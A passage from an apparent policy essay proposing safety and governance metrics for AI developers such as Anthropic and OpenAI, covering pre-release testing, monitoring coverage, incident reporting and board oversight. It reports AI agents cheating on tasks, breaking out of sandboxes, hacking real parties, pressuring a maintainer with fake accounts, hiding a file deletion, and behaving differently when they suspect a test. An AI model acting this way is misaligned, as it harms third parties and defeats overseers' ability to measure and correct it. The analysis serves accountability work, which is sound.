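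The standard would also have to cover people who aren't Claude's customers. The foreword mentions that Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, but Claude's benefits have already reached those users. The foreword mostly describes single cases, and a company with so many users can always find good ones. An assessment would also need the disappointing cases, such as health projects that tried Claude and gave up.

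### Who chooses the measures

Ortutay reported the experts' main objection, that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. The best excuse for that leeway, also in her article, is that a public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, thinks sincerity is part of the problem. She described a Silicon Valley bubble in which "they really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". People who believe that will tend to choose flattering measures without intending to mislead, because they think those measures are accurate.

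The same accurate figure can be reported as a success or a failure. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, compiled a list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). One item was that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats this as ordinary business, but Calvin sees it as a warning sign because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can supervise it. The signatories of the statement in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) share his concern, objecting that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". If the figure rose to 50%, the company could report it as progress towards prosperity, and its critics could report it as a failure on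 safety.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that it publishes a report every year, although it could do so only every two years, and that the report closes with comments from people outside its management. When Anthropic (2026) appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors and said that they hold no equity in the company. The trustees are also better informed than other outsiders because they receive the unredacted safety roadmap.

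A commentary by well-informed people with no money at stake is useful, but it falls short of assurance, which is an independent party's stated conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, that a disclosure is accurate. The trust also elects most of Anthropic's board, so if it wrote that the company was failing, it would be criticising directors it had chosen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not, and thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic plans to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. They could eventually provide more verification than a commentary.

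### Choices that cost money

Dario Amodei's reply to Calvin contains something more informative than most of the figures in the foreword. He listed things Anthropic had done over the past year that were good for safety and, in his words, "very costly to us commercially". They include:

- supporting SB 53, California's AI transparency law, when regulation was politically unpopular;
- strict biological safeguards on its models;
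- delaying its Mythos model;
- a dispute with the Pentagon;
- refusing to sell to companies based in China.

These choices are the evidence Kreps asked for when she said the real test comes once the public benefit gets expensive. Mowshowitz accepts that they cost Anthropic a lot, although he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. Amodei himself concedes that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

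Anthropic's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In his list of criticisms, Calvin pointed out that the third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. He also objected that a second, weaker framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both choices as necessary flexibility, but admitted that the company could have handled three other items on the list better.

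The two lists together show more about how Anthropic balances profit and safety than either does alone. But they come from an argument on social media, and nobody has to update them. Anthropic could include both in a benefit report and estimate the money involved. The report would cover how long the company delayed Mythos and how much revenue it lost, as well as which safety commitments it relaxed and what it gained. Anthropic would make these estimates itself, and some would be rough. Even so, a rough estimate of revenue lost to a delay would reveal more than an exact count of security flaws found, because an ordinary company has no reason to give up the revenue.

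### How far to believe a self-written report

A company's statements about itself are most believable when they make it look bad. Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing that its models had run without biological safeguards, so it is reasonable to believe this disclosure, but much less safe to assume that the company found and disclosed every such lapse. According to Webull, Anthropic acknowledged that the incident raised concerns about similar gaps elsewhere.

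A company's explanation of an incident deserves more suspicion than its report that the incident happened. Calvin also lists Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside parties. Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the model had bad goals, and later walked the letter back. Nobody disputed that the incidents had happened, but the company's account of their cause was a problem, and it is also the part that an outsider without access to the model would find hardest to check.

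Companies' own reports can't establish the causes of benefits either. According to the foreword, Claude saved the WHO's staff most of a day. That may well be true, but only the WHO knows whether a different tool would have done the same.

Such a report can put a company's goals on the public record. Once Anthropic has published its five goals, readers can spot any changes by comparing its 2026 and 2027 reports. This protection has been weak for PBCs so far because, as Willison notes, they don't have to file public documents with the tax authorities every year as nonprofits do. People could trace OpenAI's changing mission through its old tax filings, but Anthropic's earlier charters became easy to find only because the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies from Delaware and shared them online.

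### The share prospectus

Anthropic also wrote its prospectus of 26 October 2026 itself, but the prospectus carries more legal risk because investors can sue over materially false statements in it. According to its cover, neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has judged its accuracy.

The cover tells buyers about the duty to balance public benefit and profit. Anthropic adds that it created the trust to help ensure that the company balances its goals "responsibly", and directs readers to a section on the risks of its governance structure. This notice is useful to investors, who can't later claim surprise if the board turns down money. But it doesn't measure the benefit, because a warning that the board may put the mission first would be true even if the board never did.

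Unlike the benefit report, the prospectus is written for investors, as securities law intends. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticized its limited discussion of the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus to cover them. That describes the gap fairly, though Anthropic can hardly be blamed for writing to the document's intended audience.

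Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and found that the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. If he is right, Anthropic was stressing its expensive sacrifices to a safety advocate in the same week that it was playing them down to investors. Both accounts could be accurate, but someone who relied on one document would get a different idea of how the board weighs safety against those sacrifices than someone who relied on the other. This is one reason to want a single record of actual decisions.

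Google's experience is also a reason for caution about ideals in a prospectus. Its 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil." Ortutay recalls that the words had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning them. Anthropic's position is somewhat stronger because its public benefit is in its charter and its directors have a legal duty to weigh it. But neither company's prospectus included a number that investors could use to tell when the company had abandoned its ideal.

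### OpenAI's first report

OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, so its first benefit report to stockholders is due by October 2027. It also promised California an annual public report. The first was due around the end of October 2026 if the year runs from the restructuring, or is due by the end of December 2026 if OpenAI counts by calendar year.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has issued either the California report or the Delaware statement. The California report should be easy to check for, because the public is entitled to read it. The Delaware statement is harder to check for, because OpenAI could send it on time to the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and its other stockholders without having to tell anyone else.

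## Metrics for safety testing

Outsiders could judge how carefully Anthropic or OpenAI tests its AI much better from seven figures than from the broad goals in a benefit report. Several concern agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task.

| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Known weakness |
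|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested before internal use | Models that finished a fixed set of tests before staff outside the testing team used them | All models that staff began using | Quarter | The tests can be hasty |
| Models tested before release | Models whose final version finished the same tests before customers had access | All models released, including updates | Quarter | Later changes can make results out of date |
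| Results against the safety framework | Thresholds that a model stayed below, or reached with the required safeguards working | All thresholds in the framework | Each release | The company writes the thresholds |
| Days of outside testing | Days that each outside tester had the final version before release | Models released | Each release | Days don't measure the quality of access |
| Unsafe actions | Runs with at least one unsafe action | All runs in the same setting | Quarter, for each model | The rate depends on the tasks and the detector |
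| Monitored activity | Internal agent runs that a monitor reviewed | All internal agent runs, including training and tests | Quarter | Monitors miss things |
| Safety incidents | Incidents at each level of severity, with days to detection and to disclosure | Agent runs in the period | Quarter | Nobody can count an incident that nobody noticed |

Delaware's two-year reporting period is far too long for these figures. Anthropic published test results for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and by mid-November it had also released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. At that pace, a two-year figure would average about 20 models, and one badly tested model would hardly change it.

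### Tests before internal use and before release

Staff at AI companies use new models before customers do, often giving them access to the company's code and computers, so a model can do damage even if it is never released to the public. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic writes that it conducts "thorough testing" before releasing new models. It doesn't say how many models it tested or whether it ever made an exception.

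A company could make its rate of safety testing look better by choosing which models to count. Suppose its staff try out 40 versions of a model in a quarter and eight become products. If the company tests only those eight, it can report that it tested 100% of released models or 20% of the models its staff used. It should report both figures. It should also log each version on the day staff start using it, because a list drawn up at the end of the quarter can leave out versions that would embarrass the company.

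The definition of "tested" also needs a minimum amount of testing. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether Claude Mythos Preview behaved as intended before its staff could use the model in internal agent tools. That is better than no delay, but without a minimum, a model tested for a day counts the same as one tested for a month. Publishing the number of hours beside the percentage would show the difference.

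### Results against the company's own thresholds

A safety framework is supposed to work as a set of if-then rules. If a model proves capable of something dangerous, the company must have a particular safeguard working before it goes further. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call the two halves key risk indicators and key control indicators, and argue that each needs a measurable threshold. For instance, a company might promise that once a model doubles novices' success at a hazardous laboratory task, its safeguards must block 99.9% of attempts to get that help. The company would then disclose both thresholds and both results.

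Few frameworks are precise enough for this. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management group, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's 34% was the highest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only the written frameworks. Companies' actual practices may be better or worse, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The study also found that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a large part of the gap is not due to immature science.

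Results stated in words have the same problem as thresholds stated in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model and its test results, gives it a "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The risk rose without changing the rating, and a reader can't tell how much further it could rise before the rating changed to "low", or whether anything would happen then.

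Companies already have numerical results for many of the tests behind the rating. For each of these tests, they could publish the score, the threshold and the distance between them. The overall judgment could stay in words, because companies can fairly object that nobody knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that a made-up 0.3% would be worse than an honest "very low".

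### Days for outside testing

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described it as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cited a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the British government. The public learned about the decision from journalists and their unnamed sources. If Anthropic had been required to report how many days each outside tester had with the model before release, it would have had to disclose the decision itself by listing zero days for AISI.

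The number of days alone wouldn't explain the decision behind a zero or prove that the testing was good, however large it was. Testers learn more from a few days with a model whose safeguards are off than from a month with the same model refusing every dangerous request. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of an earlier model, Mythos 5, the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so the institute could see what the model itself would do. The disclosure should therefore list each tester with the dates of access, the version tested, which safeguards were on, and whether the tester was free to publish. It should count only days with the final version, because otherwise a company could give testers an early version for three months and then change it.

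### Unsafe actions per run

The clearest public example of such a rate comes from an AI security company, Gray Swan, rather than an AI developer. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an instance in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

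Anthropic's own figures look similar but measure something else. The company tested whether its models would use passwords or files from outside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

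The consequences were more serious in AISI's hacking test of Mythos 5 in July. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

These rates are not a sound basis for ranking models, because each depends on how tempting the task was and what counted as unsafe. Even one test can produce very different numbers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts at a cybersecurity benchmark by 22 models under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models had cheated in 37.1% of the attempts that passed. On average they passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all attempts. A company could correctly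 report either 37.1% or 15%, and one that wanted to look good would publish the 15%. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, found it in 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark.

Reported rates also depend on the detection method. NIST warns that its figures are what its review tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". AISI, which uses an AI monitor to label cheating, calls its rates lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. A company could report a lower rate by using a worse detector, so it should also publish an estimate of how much its detector misses.

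Averages can also hide a serious problem. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembles the one bad scenario would want to know which of the two models they are using. Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, and developers could do the same.

The cheating rate also does not measure harm. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant. For example, a steady 1% rate would be more dangerous if the agents that cheat had become much better at breaking into systems.

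### The share of agent activity that somebody monitors

A monitor, often another AI model, reads what an agent does and flags anything suspicious. Coverage measures how much of a company's agent activity is monitored, including during testing. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that includes cases from capability tests, no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident "if applied". A coverage metric would show whether it was applied. OpenAI admitted that its reasoning monitors weren't running during the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the metric would have shown that gap.

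A single figure for the share of agent activity monitored would be too easy to inflate. A company whose agents mostly do routine coding could monitor all of that work, leave a small number of hacking tests unmonitored, and still report 99%. Companies should report the monitored share separately for training, evaluations and everyday internal use. They should also say whether the monitor read the whole run or only a sample, and whether it could stop the agent or only flag the run for later review.

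Coverage also doesn't measure how many unsafe actions the monitors catch. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood". The institute checked its own cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. If a company's monitors cover 90% of runs, and a similar check finds that they catch 80% of the unsafe actions in those runs, they catch about 72% of all unsafe actions. This assumes that unsafe actions are no more common in unmonitored runs, but they may well be.

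### Incidents, and how long they took to surface

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm that its developer's safeguards were meant to prevent. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering this much bad news, which few companies do.

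But the count of 19 cases has no denominator. If they came from 10 million runs, the rate is about two per million, and if they came from 100,000 runs, it is 190 per million. The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in May and June, the company may have searched those months more thoroughly, or later cases may not have been published yet. A quarterly table that included quarters with no incidents would help distinguish between these explanations.

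The cases would also need a severity scale, and Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* offers a simple one. The project collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and an AI classifier sorted them into negligible (no real damage, 40.7%), minor (recoverable loss, 38.1%), significant (a real cost to recover, 17.1%) and severe (irreversible or critical harm, 3.4%), with a few left unrated. The definitions are usable, but the percentages are weak evidence about agents in general because the reports are unverified and come from people annoyed enough to post.

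Severity scales that measure only the damage done underrate incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In the worst of AISI's July runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted but still called the incident serious, whereas a scale based on damage done would rate it negligible. Companies should give each incident two ratings, one for the harm it caused and one for the harm it could plausibly have caused.

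Companies should also publish two intervals for each incident, the time from its start to its detection and the time from detection to disclosure, along with the median and longest of each for every quarter. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government heard about it only in September. From the total delay of about three months, readers can't tell whether OpenAI took most of that time to notice the breach, which would be a monitoring problem, or noticed it in June and was slow to disclose it, which would be a candour problem. Some laws set deadlines for disclosure, but these can't start until somebody notices the incident.

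A company that searches hard for incidents will find more of them and look worse on this metric than one that doesn't search, so companies should report the incident count alongside the monitored share. For example, twenty incidents at 95% coverage are more reassuring than two at 30%.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a company runs an agent 300 times and sees no unsafe action. If the true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, set that chance equal to 5%:

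(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a safety test finds zero failures in 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Over a million runs, which a popular product could easily reach, that would be 10,000 failures. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean runs. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit falls to about 1,000 failures per million, and a company would need about three million clean runs to lower it to one failure per million.

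Companies should therefore publish the number of runs with every rate. AISI's nine in 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. Gray Swan repeated each variant of its scenarios five times, and Faisal notes that the intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is below that range, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just above it. Readers shouldn't draw strong conclusions from the gap between Opus and Gemini without seeing Gemini's range as well.

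The same goes for Anthropic's sandbox results. If each model were tested on 1,000 scenarios, chance alone could move Mythos 5.2's score of 3.1% by about one percentage point in either direction, making it indistinguishable from Opus 5.5's 3.3%. The drop from Mythos 5's 39% is much too large to be due to chance with any reasonable number of scenarios.

The calculation also assumes that runs fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents did not fail independently when they could see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

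When failures spread like this, 300 runs provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests. Suppose the runs come from 30 teams of ten agents, and once one agent in a team cheats, all ten do. Then 300 clean runs count as only 30 clean teams, and the same formula allows a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Real teams will fall somewhere between fully independent agents and agents that always fail together, so a company that deploys its agents in groups should test them in groups and report how many groups it tested.

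### Models that suspect a test

These calculations depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in deployment, which has become doubtful. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Anthropic's internal investigations found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more aware of their own situation than its other recent models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The obvious alternative is to monitor models in deployment, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

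A model's awareness that it is being tested does no harm if the model behaves as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness affected behaviour by examining the model's internal states with interpretability tools. According to cheema, it found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave hardly any estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

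A model that suspects a test may behave better to please the testers, inflating its scores, or behave worse because it decides that nothing in a simulation matters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think the situation is fake. That seems right, because a model that wrongly treats real people as simulated is dangerous whether or not it believes they are.

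Companies could expose this problem by disclosing two rates, one from runs in which the testers told the model that it was being tested and one from otherwise identical runs in which they didn't. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) made this comparison in a single environment by adding one line to the instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice stresses that the result is tentative, and the environment was an obvious trap that Fable 5.2 may have half-recognised even without the added line. But the experiment took a couple of days, so a large company could repeat it across its whole test suite for every release.

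Without such a pair, even a large improvement is ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either could also explain why Anthropic's sandbox figure fell from 39% to 3.1%.

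### Other reasons to distrust a good score

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard, because drawing out what a model can do takes good tools, many attempts and people who know the subject. A company should therefore disclose the attempts per task, computing budget, tools and expert hours it used, and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. A score that had levelled off is decent evidence of a limit. Cheating can also make scores too high, as Kouremetis found with models that passed tasks they hadn't solved, so capability scores need an audit for cheating too.

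Developers also choose most of their own tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating, but Google's newest models were among the strongest when Gray Swan tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Any of these companies could therefore pick a test on which it looks good. The remedy is for companies to publish their list of tests before running them and then report a result for each, including any they abandoned. That still wouldn't cover dangers that nobody thought to test for, and most companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored close to zero on commitments to look for those.

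Training to the test can be hard to detect. Once a score is public, a company can train its next model on similar tasks until the score improves, without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, though a developer can still imitate their general style. In peralice's tests, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the purpose-built environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. One task doesn't prove that Anthropic trained to the test. A company could address the suspicion by disclosing which kinds of test environment it used in training, and by reporting scores on familiar tests next to scores on new ones written by outsiders. A wide gap between the two would indicate that the company had trained to the test.

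### What a confidential annex could hold

Companies have two objections to publishing all this. The first, which is serious, is that detail can help attackers. A list of the requests that got past a model's biological safeguards would show others how to get past them, and a breakdown of unmonitored activity would show an intruder where to avoid detection. The second is that competitors would learn how many models a company has in development and how its best testers work.

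Most of the harmful detail lies outside the numbers, though. Knowing that four of 2,000 attempts succeeded helps an attacker very little unless the report also includes the text of those four. A company could publish the numerators, denominators, definitions and dates. It could put the successful attacks, unfixed flaws and victims' names in a confidential annex for readers such as a regulator, an auditor or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Gray Swan already does roughly this, keeping its test items private and publishing its results.

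Monitoring coverage is harder to report because the number itself may need to stay secret. A company that monitors only 40% of its training runs has good reason not to disclose that while it is still true. It could give the current figure to the annex's readers at once and publish it a quarter or two later, which would give it time to close the gap and a deadline for doing so.

The commercial objection is weaker. If every leading developer had to report the same figures, they would all learn the same things about each other. And a count of tested models reveals far less about a company's methods than the system cards developers already publish.

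A company could use a confidential annex to hide bad results. To prevent that, the public report should list every item the company moved there, along with the reason, who has read it and the date it will become public. A company should be able to withhold how an attack worked, but it should always disclose that the attack happened and how severe it was.

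## Metrics for governance decisions

Safety tests protect people only if somebody acts on the results. A company could test a model honestly, learn that it was dangerous and release it anyway. Outsiders therefore also need to know who decides whether to release a model, who can stop a release and whether anyone has ever done so.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each created an unusual body to keep the company to its mission. Outsiders know about these bodies only from a handful of cases, and much of that information came out in court or on social media rather than in a company report.

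### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explains that it wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit properly at "key junctures", when a decision could have effects far beyond the company. Its solution was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power over the board comes from a special class of stock, one of five that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes:

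| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Casts 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | The public and the founders | Shares out the other 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters only |
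| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Has no vote unless the law requires one |

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the trust chooses four of the board's seven directors. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. The trust has five seats and four current members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

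Choosing directors is also different from deciding what to release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule sending release decisions to the board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees' right to advance notice of certain key board actions, but that right doesn't let them veto those actions. The trust could replace four directors after a reckless release, but it is much less clear who could stop the release beforehand.

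### OpenAI's two boards

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* treats this as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. It is weaker evidence that profit took priority over safety, because an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. But it showed that a board with full legal authority could fail to enforce its decision.

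The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the PBC and can remove them. Its influence has narrowed in other ways. Until 2025 profit ranked below the mission in all decisions, and Not For Private Gain notes that this now holds only for safety and security. A lot therefore depends on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Besides the mission-only rule and the annual public report, OpenAI accepted these conditions from the California Attorney General in October 2025, and Delaware secured most of them too:

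- The committee can order safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must stay off the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- Most PBC directors must be independent, as judged by the PBC's board.
- The PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
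- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone designated in his place normally makes the release decision. The committee has to step in if it disagrees.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman has since provided some evidence. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back.

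This is the best available evidence that OpenAI's structure has changed a release, and it became public only through a trial. As Not For Private Gain points out, outsiders still lack details of when and why the committee used its power. Two delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed four models, but a relaxed one if it had reviewed 40.

### The conditions a year later

Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 conditions in September 2026. It rated five as met and eight as "presumed compliant", which generally meant nobody had seen a sign of a breach. The other seven were doubtful, partly met or not yet due. One presumption was that the committee still had its contractual right to approve safety decisions, but OpenAI has published nothing about this. If lawyers who follow the company closely have to presume it, an ordinary reader can't be expected to know. Ellen Aprill,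 a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The Foundation appointed AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, as its second director who is not also on the company's board. The other nine of its 11 directors sit on both boards.

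The review is harsher about conflicts of interest. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, and the review lists Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as holding personal stakes in Cerebras. It values Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The review calls the pattern self-dealing, but the stakes alone don't prove that, since OpenAI needs chips and may have got a good price. A record of who took part in the decision and who recused themselves would be far more informative.

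These reviews come from campaigners and are not independent of each other. The report card cites Not For Private Gain. Nathan Calvin, one of that group's five authors, also compiled the list of criticisms of Anthropic. Readers can trust the count of shared directors more than the grades.

### Does structure change conduct?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the structures of three developers with their actions. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit hybrid and then to a PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with its trust. If structure had much influence, these companies should behave differently when mission and money conflict. Lévesque concludes that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any tension in favour of financial interest.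 *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an advance summary, adds that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, although they also open new routes for shareholder activism.

Dario Amodei's list of commercially costly safety decisions is the main evidence on the other side. Besides the Mythos delay and other choices already described, Mowshowitz records Amodei's support for limits on chip exports, the company's detailed safety reports and a gift of stock to a public benefit fund. Outsiders can estimate the gift's value. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic transferred 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offering price. However, the fund is Anthropic's own, and donating stock is different from slowing AI development.

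If Amodei describes even one item on the list accurately, the claim that these companies settle every tension in favour of profit is too strong. The list doesn't contradict Lévesque's more careful conclusion that structure alone doesn't force a company to follow its mission. Anthropic's founders may have delayed Mythos because they wanted to, and they might have done the same at an ordinary corporation. The list is evidence about the people in charge, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if others replaced them.

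Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. All three companies need enormous amounts of capital and compete in the same market, so the sample includes no developer free of financial pressure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described the structures of seven developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, but that is still a small sample, and the developers differ in many ways besides structure.

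Public evidence is also biased towards Lévesque's conclusion. When a company puts profit first, everyone can see the resulting product or contract, but when it turns down a contract or cancels a model for safety, the public may see nothing. A fair test would need a record of both kinds of decision.

### A map, a register and two numbers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three disclosures that a developer could make without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

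A governance map would list who can stop a large training run, a release, or an agent operating outside its closed test environment, who can override that person, and which body must be told. Anthropic could answer Frazier's question in a line or two of such a map.

A decision register is a dated record of high-stakes decisions, and staff would have to complete most of each entry before the company acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to cover five things:

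1. who supplied the evidence;
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
3. who decided;
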